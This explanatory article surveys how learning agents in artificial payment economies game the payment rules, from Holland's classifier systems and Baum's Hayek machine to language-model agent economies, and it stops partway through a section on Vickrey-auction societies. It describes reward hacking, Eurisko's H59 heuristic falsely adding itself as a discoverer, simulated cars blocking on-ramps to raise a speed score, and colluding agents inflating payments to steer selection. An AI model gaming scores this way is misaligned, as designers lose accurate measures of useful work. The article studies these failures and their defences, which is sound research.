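# How learning agents game payment rules they help to set, and the known defences

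## What it means for agents to game a payment rule

Some machine-learning systems consist of many small programs that pay one another. Each program, or agent, can do part of a shared task and holds a balance of artificial money, called its wealth. It spends money to win control of the task, earns money when other agents pay it, and sometimes collects a reward for finished work. These balances help determine which agents the training procedure copies and which it deletes. A payment rule sets who pays whom, how much and when. Researchers have built such economies since the 1980s, at first from simple if-then rules and lately from large language models. Some live networks now pay AI developers in tokens under related rules.

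An agent games the payment rule when it earns more without doing more useful work, whether or not it intends to cheat. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a procedure that keeps whatever scores highest can drift towards the scorer's mistakes, even if nothing in the system represents them as mistakes. An economy that copies its richest agents can drift in the same way, because it keeps whatever earns the most.

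### Why anyone would train agents through payments

The oldest reason is the problem of credit. If a task takes a hundred steps and the only feedback is a pass or a fail at the end, the feedback doesn't show which steps earned the pass. Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber, in *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds* (2001), give the example of directions to a station that say to turn left at the first traffic light and right at the next. A learner that finds out only whether it reached the station must discover that success depended on remembering which light it was at.

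Prices can pass reward back to the agents that helped earn it, without a central system to work out each agent's share. Agents bid for the right to act next, and the winner pays its bid to the agent that acted before it. The last agent in the chain collects the reward, so it will pay to act last. The agent before it can expect that payment, so it will pay for its own turn, and so on back to the start. After enough rounds, money reaches agents that never collect the reward themselves. Kwee and colleagues observed this in a toy maze, where the agents had to use one bit of memory to record which side they had started from. After about 1,000 attempts, the population had shrunk from perhaps 1,000 or more agents to eight, which together followed a working route. All the bids, including those of the agents at the start of the route, had settled at 100, the size of the reward.

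Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025), in *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, argue that a market can also divide labour, spreading a complex task over agents that are each too weak or too ignorant to do all of it. Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Economy of Minds*, add that the alternative, a central coordinator that assigns every job, becomes a bottleneck and a single point of failure. They built an economy of language-model agents, each restricted to short outputs, and trained it on school and competition mathematics. Their best run went from solving 15.9% of test problems to 57.0%, compared with 51.9% for the same model working alone without the length limit. The average across their runs reached 43.9%. Payments therefore organised weak agents into a much stronger group, but on that model the claim that the group beats a single capable agent depends on the best run.

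The schemes differ mainly in what is for sale. In a five-page position paper with no experiments, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh use the name "deep market" for a scheme with one good, which is the whole state of the task together with the right to act on it and collect what it yields. The highest bidder buys it, acts and sells it on. Most of the older systems fit this description, including John Holland's classifier systems, Eric Baum's Hayek machine and a 2020 variant with second-price auctions. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose a "wide market", which splits the state into separate goods so that an agent buys only the portion it knows how to improve and need not price the rest. This requires computing prices at which all the goods sell, and they assume a method for doing so without supplying one.

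They also sketch a market of language models, in which agents bid to add the next step to a chain of reasoning and human feedback determines the payment for the final answer. Other schemes replace the auction with rewards that agents give one another, or with payments for the scores they give one another.

### One round of honest trade

The numbers in the following ledger are invented. The ledger follows the payment rule that Qi and colleagues use, a version of Holland's bucket brigade. The winner of each auction pays its bid to the agent that acted before it, and the first winner pays the house, an account outside the population.

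For example, three agents might solve a mathematics problem in stages. Agent A restates the problem, B works out a plan, and C writes the answer. A wins the first auction with a bid of 30 and pays the house. B wins the next turn with a bid of 50 and pays A. C wins the last turn with a bid of 80, pays B, and submits an answer. An automatic checker then awards C 100.

The 100 is external reward: money that enters the population from outside, normally because of a score on the task. The payments of 50 and 80 are internal transfers, from one agent in the population to another. A's profit is 50 − 30 = 20, B's is 80 − 50 = 30, and C's is 100 − 80 = 20. Together they make 70, which is the external reward less the 30 that went to the house. The same identity holds for any round:

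total profit = external reward − payments to the house + money created

In this round nobody created any money, so the last term is zero.

The objective is what the designer wants, here a correct solution. The score is the measurable stand-in that the designer pays for, here the checker's verdict. In the honest round, C's answer is right and the checker accepts it, so the score matches the objective.

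### Three ways to game the same ledger

Suppose the accounting program debits C only 60 for its turn but still credits B with 80. C's profit rises to 40, the others keep theirs, and the total comes to 90. The extra 20 is money creation, a gain that came from neither another agent nor an external reward. No agent has to tamper with the accounts to profit from such an error. Agents that happen to trade where it occurs grow richer than the rest, so selection favours them. Kwee and colleagues criticise Holland's original scheme for this flaw, saying that money in it could be "generated out of nothing".

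Suppose the accounting error is now fixed and C pays B 200. C loses 100 on the round and B gains 150, so their joint profit is still 50 and no money has been created. But the training procedure uses individual balances. Honest trade would have earned B only 30, and a procedure that copies the richest agents will copy B. B and C are acting as a coalition, a group of agents whose joint earnings matter to its members or to selection. They might be copies of one program, or two accounts that one party runs under false identities.

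The trick requires C to have savings of at least 100 to end the round solvent. Under Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's algorithm, which caps every bid at the bidder's wealth, C needs the full 200 before the auction opens. The bid of 200 also helps the pair by shutting out every honest rival for C's turn, since none of them could afford more than 100.

In the last case, C submits a wrong answer and the checker accepts it, but no agent manipulates the payments. A, B and C make 20, 30 and 20 and every account balances, but the designer has paid 100 and got nothing of value. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains that a checker can allow this because it compresses many different outputs into one number, so a valid proof and a fabricated one can receive the same score. The pricing makes this worse because it passes credit back along the chain, as the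 designer intended, and so rewards the agents that prepared the wrong answer. B earns 30 for handing over a state from which C could fool the checker, and A earns 20 for the state before that.

| | Honest round | Faulty books | Inflated payment | Fooled checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's profit | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| B's profit | 30 | 30 | 150 | 30 |
| C's profit | 20 | 40 | −100 | 20 |
| B and C together | 50 | 70 | 50 | 50 |
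| All three | 70 | 90 | 70 | 70 |
| Correct answer? | yes | yes | yes | no |

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes exploits of a flawed score from exploits of bugs in the surrounding environment. A designer deals with a flawed score by changing what earns reward, and with a bug by repairing the environment. The faulty books are a bug, and the fooled checker is a flawed score. The inflated payment is best understood as a flawed score one level up, in selection. The books and the checker both work, but selection uses wealth as a measure of usefulness, and B has raised its wealth without becoming more useful.

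### What the standard safeguards cover

Conservation of money means that in every internal transfer, one agent receives exactly what another pays. It rules out faulty books, where 60 leaves one account and 80 arrives in the other, but it doesn't prevent an inflated payment, where 200 leaves and 200 arrives.

A truthful mechanism is a rule under which no single agent gains by misreporting what it knows or values. The ledger's rule is not truthful. C expects 100 from its turn, so if its best rival bids 60, C keeps 39 by bidding 61 but only 20 by bidding 80. The standard remedy is the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the runner-up's bid. C then pays 60 whether it bids 61 or 100. It cannot gain by misreporting its value, since a lower bid risks losing a profitable turn and a higher one risks winning a turn at a loss. Truthfulness would therefore stop C from bidding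 below its value, which is a fourth and milder way to profit at B's expense. It does not guarantee protection against the inflated payment, because it only ensures that an agent cannot gain by misreporting on its own, and C already accepts a loss of 100 to help its partner B.

A rule is collusion-proof if no coalition gains by coordinating its reports or payments. This property is meant to prevent the inflated payment, but whether it does depends on how gains are measured. B and C have a combined 50 both before and after the payment, so a designer who checked joint profits would find no fault with the ledger's rule on this point. But the training procedure selects on B's balance alone, so B gains many more copies. A guarantee against collusion is worth having only if it covers whatever quantity selection is based on. Qi and colleagues observe that transfers inside a coalition cancel, so whether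 the coalition can last depends on its income from outside.

None of these properties stops an agent from fooling the checker. They govern how reports turn into payments and how payments turn into balances, but they take the 100 from outside as given. When C fools the checker, C still pays B in full, so money is conserved. C expects to receive 100, so its bid can be truthful, and it needs no accomplice. A rule with all three properties would pass the undeserved 100 back down the chain more accurately than the ledger's rule does. The only remedies are a better checker or a separate measurement of the objective, both of which are outside the payment rule.

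### Reward hacking, defined

The fooled checker is an instance of reward hacking: raising the score, and so the reward, without serving the objective. The formal definition goes back to Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Call a complete way of behaving a policy, and write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the average total reward that policy π earns under two different reward functions. The two functions are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

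J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If J₁ is the score and J₂ is the designer's objective, moving from π to π′ raises the score but lowers the objective.

Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the score counts only the attic, the robot scores higher by cleaning the attic (score 1, true value 1) than by cleaning the other two rooms (score 0, true value 2), so the score is hackable. If the score counts the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists, even though the kitchen is still missing. Incomplete scores can therefore be safe, but they seldom are. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the set of policies includes all randomised policies, a score is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the objective does, or if either the score or the objective is constant. For any finite set of policies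 that differ in what they do, there is always a safe score outside these cases.

Skalse and colleagues stress that hacking is possible with a hackable pair but far from guaranteed. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that hackability does not determine whether the policy that training produces is beneficial, harmful or disastrous. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, found the 2022 standard too strict to be useful and defined their own relative to an ordinary base policy. They consider a score reasonable if it correlates with the objective over the situations that the base policy meets, and they say hacking occurs when a policy trained on that score does worse on the objective than the base policy did.

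In one of their tests, a few self-driving cars in a traffic simulator learned to raise average speed, a sensible stand-in for short commutes. They did so by blocking the on-ramps, which kept highway traffic flowing freely while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. The true reward fell from about −2,280 under ordinary driving to about −57,400.

Wahi recently described the typical case of hacking as a training step after which the expected score is higher but the expected quality of the work, independently assessed, is lower. He adds that an exploit can also raise the score and leave quality unchanged. In his own example, an automatic revision of a prompt raised a judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the vocabulary the judge preferred, while the system's precision at identifying defects did not change. The baseline test of Laidlaw and colleagues would not count this as hacking,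 because nothing got worse. The broader definition, which includes such cases, is the right one for a payment rule, because an agent that earns 100 for raising its score without improving its work still receives the money and grows as a result.

An auction can also drive out honest agents when the score is hackable. Suppose an honest version of C solves the problem seven times in ten, so that its turn is worth 70 on average, while another version fools the checker every time and earns 100. The second version can bid 80 and still make 20 a round. The honest version, the only one that serves the objective, loses an average of 10 a round and eventually goes bankrupt if it matches that bid, and never gets a turn if it doesn't. This example is calculated from the payment rule, not observed in an experiment, but it assumes only a checker that can be fooled and ordinary competition.

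### Why it matters that the agents set the payments

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards that come from outside, and it normally affects them through its work on the task. In a payment economy, most agents' income depends on what other agents decide to pay. In the honest round, A and B receive 130 between them, and none of it comes from the checker. Each payment gives an estimate of what the previous agent's work was worth, and it also moves the wealth by which selection judges both parties. Whoever chooses the amount can therefore make the estimate less accurate in order to shift wealth. The search that makes agents better at the task will also make them better at choosing amounts, and it cannot separate useful skill at bidding from skill at gaming the payment rule.

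One response is to stop agents from choosing their own bids. Qi and colleagues tried bids named by the language model, bids proportional to wealth, and a single bid for everyone. They settled on a rule that sets each new agent's bid slightly above the highest competing bid and never changes it. They report that this rule worked best, and connect it with Baum's earlier finding that adjustable bids can set off speculative bubbles.

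Even when each agent's bid is fixed, the population still determines prices, because agents that bid too much go bankrupt while cheap, profitable ones get copied. Qi and colleagues prove that, in a recurring situation, the highest bid among the long-run survivors ends up no higher than the value of the best available agent and at most one small increment below it. The proof assumes stable, bounded payoffs and a steady chance that near-optimal newcomers arrive.

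"Value" in that theorem means the immediate external reward plus the next agent's bid, both measured in money. If the checker accepts wrong answers, bids will converge on the value of producing wrong answers that pass. If an agent further along the chain overpays, the overpayment counts as value as long as that agent stays solvent.

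## Eurisko, classifier systems and the Hayek machine

Learning programs found ways to inflate their own ratings before anyone gave them money. *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes a program that looked for new ideas in fields such as set theory, chip design and the building of fleets for a wargame. It also looked for new heuristics, the rules of thumb that steered its search. Each idea and heuristic had a record with a rating called Worth, between 0 and 1,000. Worth was meant to reflect past usefulness, such as how little computing time an item had wasted and how many interesting analogies it had led to. Eurisko considered Worth when choosing which heuristics to run, so a highly rated heuristic got more chances to act, much as a rich agent does in a payment economy.

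### The heuristic that signed other rules' discoveries

One of the first heuristics that Eurisko produced, labelled H59, soon reached a Worth of 999. Lenat couldn't at first see what made it so good. Closer monitoring showed that whenever Eurisko recorded a new conjecture with a high rating, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. It did not list itself as the creator of other heuristics.

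Lenat found this kind of trick hard to prevent because Eurisko's heuristics could read and change Eurisko's own code, including any ordinary safeguard he added. He settled on a small "meta-level" of protected code that the rest of the system could not modify.

He does not list what the protected code contained. If it covered the routine that computes Worth but left the list of discoverers open to editing, the routine would have run correctly on a false entry, and H59 would have kept its Worth of 999. To stop H59, the protected code also has to control what can add names to that list.

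During the wargame runs, Lenat also checked the results by hand about every 12 hours of machine time. He deleted heuristics he thought invalid and rewarded those he understood and liked. Eurisko removed another faulty heuristic without his help. The heuristic was that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be deleted, and it was among the first that Eurisko deleted when applying it.

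In the wargame, Eurisko used the same kind of search with a different objective. Its fleets won a national tournament in 1981 and 1982, largely by exploiting gaps in the rules. Under one rule, a hit on a ship's crew cut it to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 crew and put 101 aboard, so the first hit left 100 and did no harm. These loopholes helped Lenat win the tournament, as he intended, whereas H59 undermined his use of Worth to identify useful heuristics.

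Miller and Drexler (1988), in *Comparative Ecology*, treated H59's behaviour as what one should expect from Eurisko. They compared several evolving systems by the strategy that is evolutionarily stable in each, meaning that no other strategy can invade once it dominates. For Eurisko, they named "self-rewarding" as that strategy. They offered these classifications as hypotheses to test. Lenat describes one case of the behaviour but does not report how often it happened.

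They preferred a market inside the computer, with ownership and a conserved currency built into the machine, where programs "could no more steal than human entities can travel faster than light". Baum later drew on their work for the Hayek machine. John Holland's economy of rules, which came before the Hayek machine, had neither secure ownership nor conserved money.

### Holland's bucket brigade

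Holland called his systems classifier systems, and each rule in them a classifier. As Kwee and colleagues describe the scheme, one cycle runs as follows:

1. A public list holds messages, which are strings of bits. Some come from the environment and some from classifiers.
2. Each classifier has a condition and an action. If its condition matches a message on the list, it makes a bid based on its strength, which serves as its wealth.
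3. The highest bidders place their own messages on the list for the next cycle. Several classifiers can win at once.
4. Each winner pays its bid, and the system divides the money among the classifiers whose messages in the previous cycle triggered the winner.
5. Some messages cause an action in the environment, such as moving a robot one step. If an outside critic judges the result useful, it raises the strengths of the classifiers active at that moment.
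6. Bankrupt classifiers disappear, and new ones take their places with a starting sum of money.

Step 4 passes credit back along the chain, as in the simpler ledger with one winner per turn. Step 5 causes trouble when several rules are active, because the system has no record of which ones earned the reward and usually shares it among them all.

When rules share a reward equally, a rule that lowers the success rate can still make a profit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four useful rules are active when a task ends and together succeed 90% of the time. Each pays 10 to be active, and success brings 100, split equally, so each receives 22.5 on average and makes a profit of 12.5. A fifth rule then learns to be active at the end too, and its action interferes, cutting the success rate to 70%. Each of the five now receives 14 on average and makes a profit of 4.

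The intruder profits even though the system earns 20 less per attempt. The intruder would keep profiting as long as the success rate stayed above 50%, because a fifth of an average payoff above 50 is more than the 10 it pays. The useful rules would also stay solvent down to that rate, so no bankruptcy would reveal the problem.

Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, called this a tragedy of the commons, because a rule can profit by being active when the reward is paid even if its action harms the system. They saw this as a main reason classifier systems had rarely kept chains of more than a few rules stable. But they noted that another difference from their own system, Hayek, could also explain the short chains. Classifier systems assess progress after a single action, while Hayek's agents carry out long sequences of actions before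 another agent has to value the result. A valuation is much easier to learn when the step is large enough to make visible progress.

### Schmidhuber's conservation rule

In 1987, Jürgen Schmidhuber criticised Holland's system for not conserving money. Step 6 creates one loophole, because each replacement classifier starts with money that no other classifier has paid. If it spends that money on a worthless turn, the classifiers before it get richer although no classifier has done anything useful. This income would continue if bankrupt classifiers were replaced often.

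Schmidhuber's alternative was a family of systems called PSALMs (Prototypical Self-referential Associating Learning Mechanisms). Their agents bid for actions as Holland's did, but some actions built or modified other agents, or transferred credit between them. The agents were meant to learn how to assign credit as well as how to do the task. To keep this within bounds, Schmidhuber required total credit to stay constant except for external reward and consumption. Kwee and colleagues, who included Schmidhuber, call the PSALMs the first systems to enforce this rule. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh also credit him with adding conservation to Holland's scheme. In 1989 Schmidhuber applied the idea to a neural network, using connection strengths as money.

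Conserving money did not prevent theft. In PSALM3, the version closest to the Hayek machine, an agent could take money from another and use it for a while on something that did not help the system, without changing the total.

### The rules of the Hayek machine

Eric Baum responded by giving everything an owner. *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (Baum, 1996) introduced the first Hayek machine, and later versions changed the language its agents were written in. The rules below are those of Hayek3, the version that produced Baum and Durdanovic's main results.

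One agent at a time owns the whole world, and only the owner may act on it, collect a reward from it and sell it. A series of auctions decides who the owner is. In each auction, every agent runs its program on a simulated copy of the current situation. The program returns a number, in effect an estimate of the value of the resulting situation, and the agent bids that number or its entire wealth, whichever is less. As in the earlier ledger, the highest bidder pays the previous winner, acts, and collects any reward plus the next winning bid. The first winner's payment leaves the economy.

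An owner can keep the world by outbidding the other agents, which costs it nothing because it pays itself. Selling is therefore voluntary, as Baum's argument requires.

The population grows when agents invest in children. In each auction, any agent with more than ten times a fixed sum, W_init, creates a mutated copy of itself and gives it W_init from its own wealth as starting capital. In return, the child normally pays its creator a tenth of its profits plus a small constant amount. Baum and Durdanovic found that varying the profit share between zero and a quarter changed performance little.

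W_init starts at zero, so the first agents can create children freely. Once an agent earns a reward, the system raises W_init to the largest payoff, which gives a newcomer enough money for any reasonable bid. In a run with stacks of up to 200 blocks, where the reward equals the height of the stack, W_init rises to 200. A newcomer can therefore afford a very bad bid, but probably only one. The system removes an agent as soon as its wealth falls below its starting capital, and returns what is left to its creator.

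Each agent also pays a tax for computation, a millionth of a unit per instruction in the best runs. The tax pushes agents to be quick, but it also takes money out of their economy, so Baum and Durdanovic had to keep it small.

In a more elaborate version of the machine, some agents specialised in writing others, and a creator earned a share of the profits its creations later made. Unlike the credit that H59 obtained, this share came out of another agent's earnings. After a week this version did 30% to 50% better than a control that discarded the creators' work and used random mutations instead. It did no better than the simpler machine, though, because its way of building agents took so much computing time.

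One solved puzzle illustrates the main payments. It comes from Rush Hour, a game in which the player slides cars around a six-by-six grid to let a marked car out. Four agents solved it together. The profits below are calculated from the bids that Baum and Durdanovic list, before tax and profit shares.

| Agent | Paid for the world | Received | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1052 | 6.749 | 7.369 from A1011 | 0.620 |
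| A1011 | 7.369 | 9.208 from A1006 | 1.839 |
| A1006 | 9.208 | 13.741 from A1198 | 4.533 |
| A1198 | 13.741 | 13 from the world | −0.741 |
| All four | | | 6.251 |

The total equals the reward of 13 minus the 6.749 that left the economy in the first auction, so all the money is accounted for. A1198 won two auctions. In the second it bid 13.853, which it paid to itself, and so kept the world long enough to finish. It had slightly overpaid for this puzzle but made money on others.

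Later designers kept this chain of sales. *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also uses it, but with second-price auctions. Qi and colleagues replaced the hand-specified programs with language models given different prompts.

### Why a newcomer should have to be useful

Baum's central claim is that a new agent can earn money only by increasing what the world pays, provided that everything has an owner, trade is voluntary and trades conserve money. The abstract of his 1998 manifesto (reproduced in the Emergent Epistemology Salon reading group's notes, *Manifesto for an Evolutionary Economics of Intelligence*, 2007) compares his result to the First Theorem of Welfare Economics. That theorem gives conditions under which nobody in a competitive market could do better without somebody else doing worse.

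The reasoning fits on one line. Let g be the newcomer's gain, h the combined change in everyone else's profits, and ΔR the change in what the world pays. Leaving aside tax and the first auction's payment,

g + h = ΔR + money created.

Conservation makes the last term zero. If the other agents accept only trades that leave them no worse off, h cannot be negative. A newcomer with a positive g must then have raised ΔR by at least g. If money can be created, g can be positive while the world pays nothing extra. If agents can take things without their owners' consent, h can be negative, and the newcomer can profit from the others' losses.

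Even when every sale is voluntary, this still lets an agent profit by making the system slightly worse. In the earlier ledger, C bought B's work for 80 and turned it into a reward of 100. Suppose a newcomer, D, can make only 95 from the same situation. D bids 81 and wins. B is 1 better off and D makes 14, but C, which took no part in the trade, loses the 20 it used to earn. The changes sum to 14 + 1 − 20 = −5, so the agents together earn 5 less than before.

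A rational C would prevent this by raising its bid above 95, where D would lose money and C would still make a small profit. So agents must bid close to full value when a rival appears, as well as refuse bad deals. In Hayek3 an agent's program fixes how it bids, so the higher bid may have to come from a mutated child of C. The 1996 abstract states the entry condition more carefully: a new agent can enter if and only if it has greater expected utility than its direct competitors. The argument therefore describes where competition should push the population over time, but doesn't guarantee that each new agent is an improvement.

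Baum and Durdanovic started with agents made of random code. They hoped that other agents would exploit the irrational ones until these went broke, and that the survivors would behave as if they were rational. The bids partly support this. In successful runs, the final bid came to track the reward closely, and first bids separated from last bids as the system learned to tell promising positions from poor ones. Chains of hundreds of agents also stayed solvent with a single reward at the end, which could hardly happen if most buyers were overpaying.

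Newcomers are a continuing exception, however. Baum and Durdanovic report that new agents frequently made the system fail, which kept its actual earnings below its score. They calculated the score only on problems during which no new agent had entered. The score fairly measures what the established population could do, and they could get that performance at any time by suspending the creation of agents. But it leaves out the periods when new agents were entering, which is when the premise of rationality was weakest.

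This problem was worse in the replication by Kwee and colleagues, who rebuilt a later version, Hayek4, and gave it five rules that together could copy stacks of any height. With no newcomers, the five rules reached stacks of 20 blocks within 800 problems and 30 within 1,000. When the rules were allowed to have children, even exact copies, progress slowed sharply. Kwee and colleagues suspected that the children were disrupting the group, because each newcomer entered with a bid just above the best existing one and so always won. Starting from nothing, their system typically got stuck at stacks of five blocks, and they wrote that making Hayek stable "still seems to remain an art". They had changed several details, including using a fixed reward of 100 instead of one that grew with the stack, so their results are not a clean test of the original. The results do show that bankruptcy can be too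 slow at removing bad rules when new ones keep arriving and winning.

Exploitation may also fail to remove every irrational agent. Miller and Drexler simulated a repeated game in which two players can cooperate or cheat. "Suckers" always cooperate, "con men" always cheat, and "tit for tat" cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. The con men multiplied by exploiting the suckers until suckers became scarce, and tit for tat then drove the con men to extinction. The remaining suckers survived because no con men were left to cheat them. Points in that game come from outside, so it only loosely models a market with conserved money. Still, an agent that would overpay for a certain situation loses nothing until another agent sells it that situation, so it may remain in the population and be exploited later.

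### What the machine learned

Baum and Durdanovic tested Hayek mainly on Blocks World, a standard puzzle for learning and planning programs. Their version has four stacks of coloured blocks. The system must make the second stack match the first by moving one block at a time among the last three stacks. When it declares that it has finished, it receives a reward equal to the height of the stack if the match is exact, and nothing otherwise. Random guessing has almost no chance of success with tall stacks, because at 200 blocks there are roughly 10^100 possible positions and only one earns the reward.

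After about a week on a 1990s desktop computer, the best run solved almost 90% of problems with goal stacks 200 blocks high. By then the population had three kinds of agent. A few removed wrong blocks from the target stack, about a thousand tried different ways of adding correct ones, and the rest declared the job finished. Hundreds of agents could act in turn on one problem.

The best competing learning method in their comparison managed stacks of at most eight blocks. Both figures depend on an instruction the designers supplied, called NumCorrect, which counts how many blocks at the bottom of the copy are correct. The agents' bids amounted to a constant multiple of this count plus another constant, so the instruction gave them most of what they needed to value a position. Without it, Hayek solved stacks of about 50 blocks, and the best competitor, a neural network, solved stacks of four.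 The competitors also had an easier version of the task, in which they did not have to recognise when they had finished.

Planning programs had already solved problems with more than eight blocks. One had solved a related problem with 100 blocks in 11 minutes, though its blocks all started separately on the table and a person had given it the goal. Hayek had to learn from the rewards alone that its task was to copy a stack.

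The first Hayek machine needed even more help, because it solved large problems only when it was also rewarded for partial progress. *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents* (Baum, 1999) states this condition when it claims that the machine solved Blocks World problems of any size. Baum and Durdanovic trace the difficulty to the payment rule. An agent survives only if, on average, it sells the world for more than it paid, so bids have to rise along the chain. Some good programs that a human could write need a high bidder to act before a low bidder, but in this economy the high bidder would go broke.

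In a separate set of experiments, Hayek learned to solve about half of each randomly scrambled Rubik's cube. In one run, which paid for pieces placed correctly in a fixed order, it could place about ten, enough to complete the first layer and add two pieces of the middle one. In another run, which paid only for a complete solution, it solved 80% of cubes scrambled with 20 quarter-turns and 40% of those scrambled with 30. Every version stopped improving after a few days. On Rush Hour, Hayek solved 15 of the 40 commercial puzzles across all its runs, but at most nine in a single run. A rival evolutionary method solved none.

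### Breaking the rules on purpose

Success on these puzzles doesn't show that the payment rules caused it. Baum and Durdanovic therefore ran versions with one of the rules broken.

When money was not conserved in the Hayek machine, the system learned to exploit every way of creating money that it found, and cooperation on the actual problems disappeared. Giving new agents starting money from outside the system broke conservation, and so did bugs in the code, more than once.

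Suppose a newcomer arrives with 200 in outside money, pays all of it to B for the world, and does nothing useful. B is 200 richer, although the world has paid no reward. Agents will then profit from selling to newcomers even if no one ever solves a problem. Under Hayek's own rule, however, the newcomer's creator supplies the 200. If B is the creator, it only gets its own money back. If another agent is the creator, that agent loses the 200 that B gains and has less to spend on another child.

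Hayek also failed when it lost too much money. A computation tax above about a hundred-thousandth of a unit per instruction drained the economy, and the population collapsed to more or less random agents. Baum and Durdanovic could not establish any difference between rates below that level. Hayek can therefore work when a little money leaks out, but not when agents have a source of free money.

To test property rights, they kept everything else the same but replaced the rule that the highest bidder wins with a lottery, as some classifier systems do. An agent's chance of winning was proportional to its bid. These runs never solved problems with more than six blocks, even with NumCorrect, and made no progress on Rubik's cube.

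A lottery weakens ownership because a high bid no longer lets the owner keep the world. If the best agent bids 80 and a thousand poor ones bid 1 each, the best agent wins only 80 times in 1,080, or about 7% of the time. Usually a poor agent gets the world for 1, and an owner that had brought it into a valuable state loses nearly all of that value.

But the lottery also sometimes picks the wrong agent, which would hurt a long chain even if every agent had ideal incentives. If a task takes 100 auctions and each one has a 1% chance of choosing an agent that ruins it, the system finishes only about 37% of the time. The control doesn't separate this damage from the damage to incentives. Switching a population trained under the lottery back to the highest-bidder rule would have helped separate the two, but Baum and Durdanovic report no such test.

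The evidence on money creation is more convincing, because it includes exploits that nobody had planned and the behaviour matches the predicted mechanism. But Baum and Durdanovic describe these runs in only a few sentences, without learning curves or the number of runs. They show that the failure happened but say little about how quickly or reliably it occurred.

### Coalitions and bad rewards under Hayek's rules

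None of these runs was designed to test whether agents would form coalitions. In Blocks World an agent could look at blocks, move them, do arithmetic and declare the problem finished. It had no instruction for finding out who owned the world or who would buy it next. Two agents could have coordinated only through the blocks, for example if one left an unusual arrangement and the other bid high on seeing it. No cartel appeared among these agents, but that is weak evidence about agents that can recognise their partners.

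The rules allow the inflated payment described earlier. With W_init at 200, an agent must have more than 2,000 before it can create a child. Suppose B and C have 1,200 each, so neither can. If C now pays B 900 more than the world is worth, B has 2,100 and C has 300. B can create a child, and C is still above the 200 at which the system would remove it. C cannot keep overpaying for long without new income, but by then B has already created a child. This is a calculation from the rules, not something Baum and Durdanovic observed.

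Baum's argument rules out such a payment by assuming that each agent pursues its own profit. C is irrational by that standard and should go broke. The assumption no longer holds if C's losses help copies of C, or if the same party runs both accounts.

A faulty external reward, however, violates none of Baum's conditions. He assumes that the world pays only for what the designer wants. This was true in Blocks World, where the system checked the whole stack before paying. If the check had skipped the top block, an agent could have saved effort by leaving that block wrong and still been paid within the rules. It could have outbid agents that did the whole job, and the market would have passed its income back to the agents whose earlier moves set up its own.

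The Rubik's cube runs come closest to such a case. In some of them, Hayek was rewarded for the number of coloured squares it left in the right place, although the aim was to solve the cube. These goals can conflict, because finishing a cube often means disturbing parts that are already correct. Hayek learned to add about 20 correct squares and then stopped improving. But it also stalled when rewarded only for a complete solution, and Baum and Durdanovic attribute the stalling to the length of the code the next step would have required. The plateau therefore cannot be blamed on the partial reward.

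## Second-price auctions for the right to act

Winners in the Hayek machine pay their own bids, so an agent can profit only by shading its bid, or bidding less than its turn is worth. The best bid depends on what its rivals will bid. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives the standard formula for a simple case in which n bidders draw their values uniformly from the same range. Each does best to bid (n − 1)/n of its value if the others do the same. That is half its value with two bidders and nine-tenths with ten.

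Shading weakens the signal that payments carry back along a chain. If every winner bids half of what it expects to receive, a final reward of 100 becomes 50 one step back, 25 two steps back and 12.5 three steps back. Shading can also put the wrong agent in control. Under the formula, all agents shade by the same fraction, so the best agent still wins, but learning agents may shade unevenly. For example, an agent that bids 75 for a turn worth 100 loses to one that bids 78 for a turn worth 80.

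### Why a second-price bidder can be honest

The second-price auction, in which the winner pays the runner-up's bid, is also called a Vickrey auction, after the economist William Vickrey, who analysed it in 1961. Suppose an agent's turn is worth 10. Its profit depends on its bid and the best rival bid as follows:

| Agent's bid | Best rival bids 8 | Best rival bids 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 (too low) | loses, 0 | loses, 0 |
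| 10 (honest) | wins, pays 8, gains 2 | loses, 0 |
| 13 (too high) | wins, pays 8, gains 2 | wins, pays 12, loses 2 |

The honest bid does at least as well as the other two in each column, and the same holds for any numbers. Let v be the agent's value and m the highest rival bid. The agent gets v − m if it wins and 0 if it loses, so its own bid affects only whether it wins. Winning is better when m is below v, and losing is better when m is above v. A bid of v wins in the first case and loses in the second.

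In *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction* (2006), Ausubel and Milgrom prove a version of a known theorem. Under weak assumptions, only Vickrey's pricing makes honesty the best policy for every bidder, always gives the item to whoever values it most, and involves no payments to or from losers. A designer who wants all three properties therefore has little choice about what the winner pays. In a payment economy, the remaining choice is how much to give the agent that acted before.

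### The cloned Vickrey society

Michael Chang and four co-authors built a learning system on this auction in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*. Each agent has one fixed action, such as "move left", and a small neural network that computes a bid from the current state. The agents have no savings and cannot go bankrupt. Training uses each agent's profits to make its more profitable bids more likely.

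If agent i wins the auction in state sₜ, its profit is

Uᵢ(sₜ) = r(sₜ, i) + γ · maxₖ bₖ(sₜ₊₁) − max_{j≠i} bⱼ(sₜ).

The first term is the external reward for the agent's action. The second is the highest bid in the next auction, multiplied by a discount γ, which was 0.99 in the experiments. The last is the price the winner pays, which is the highest bid by any other agent in the current auction, while losers get 0.

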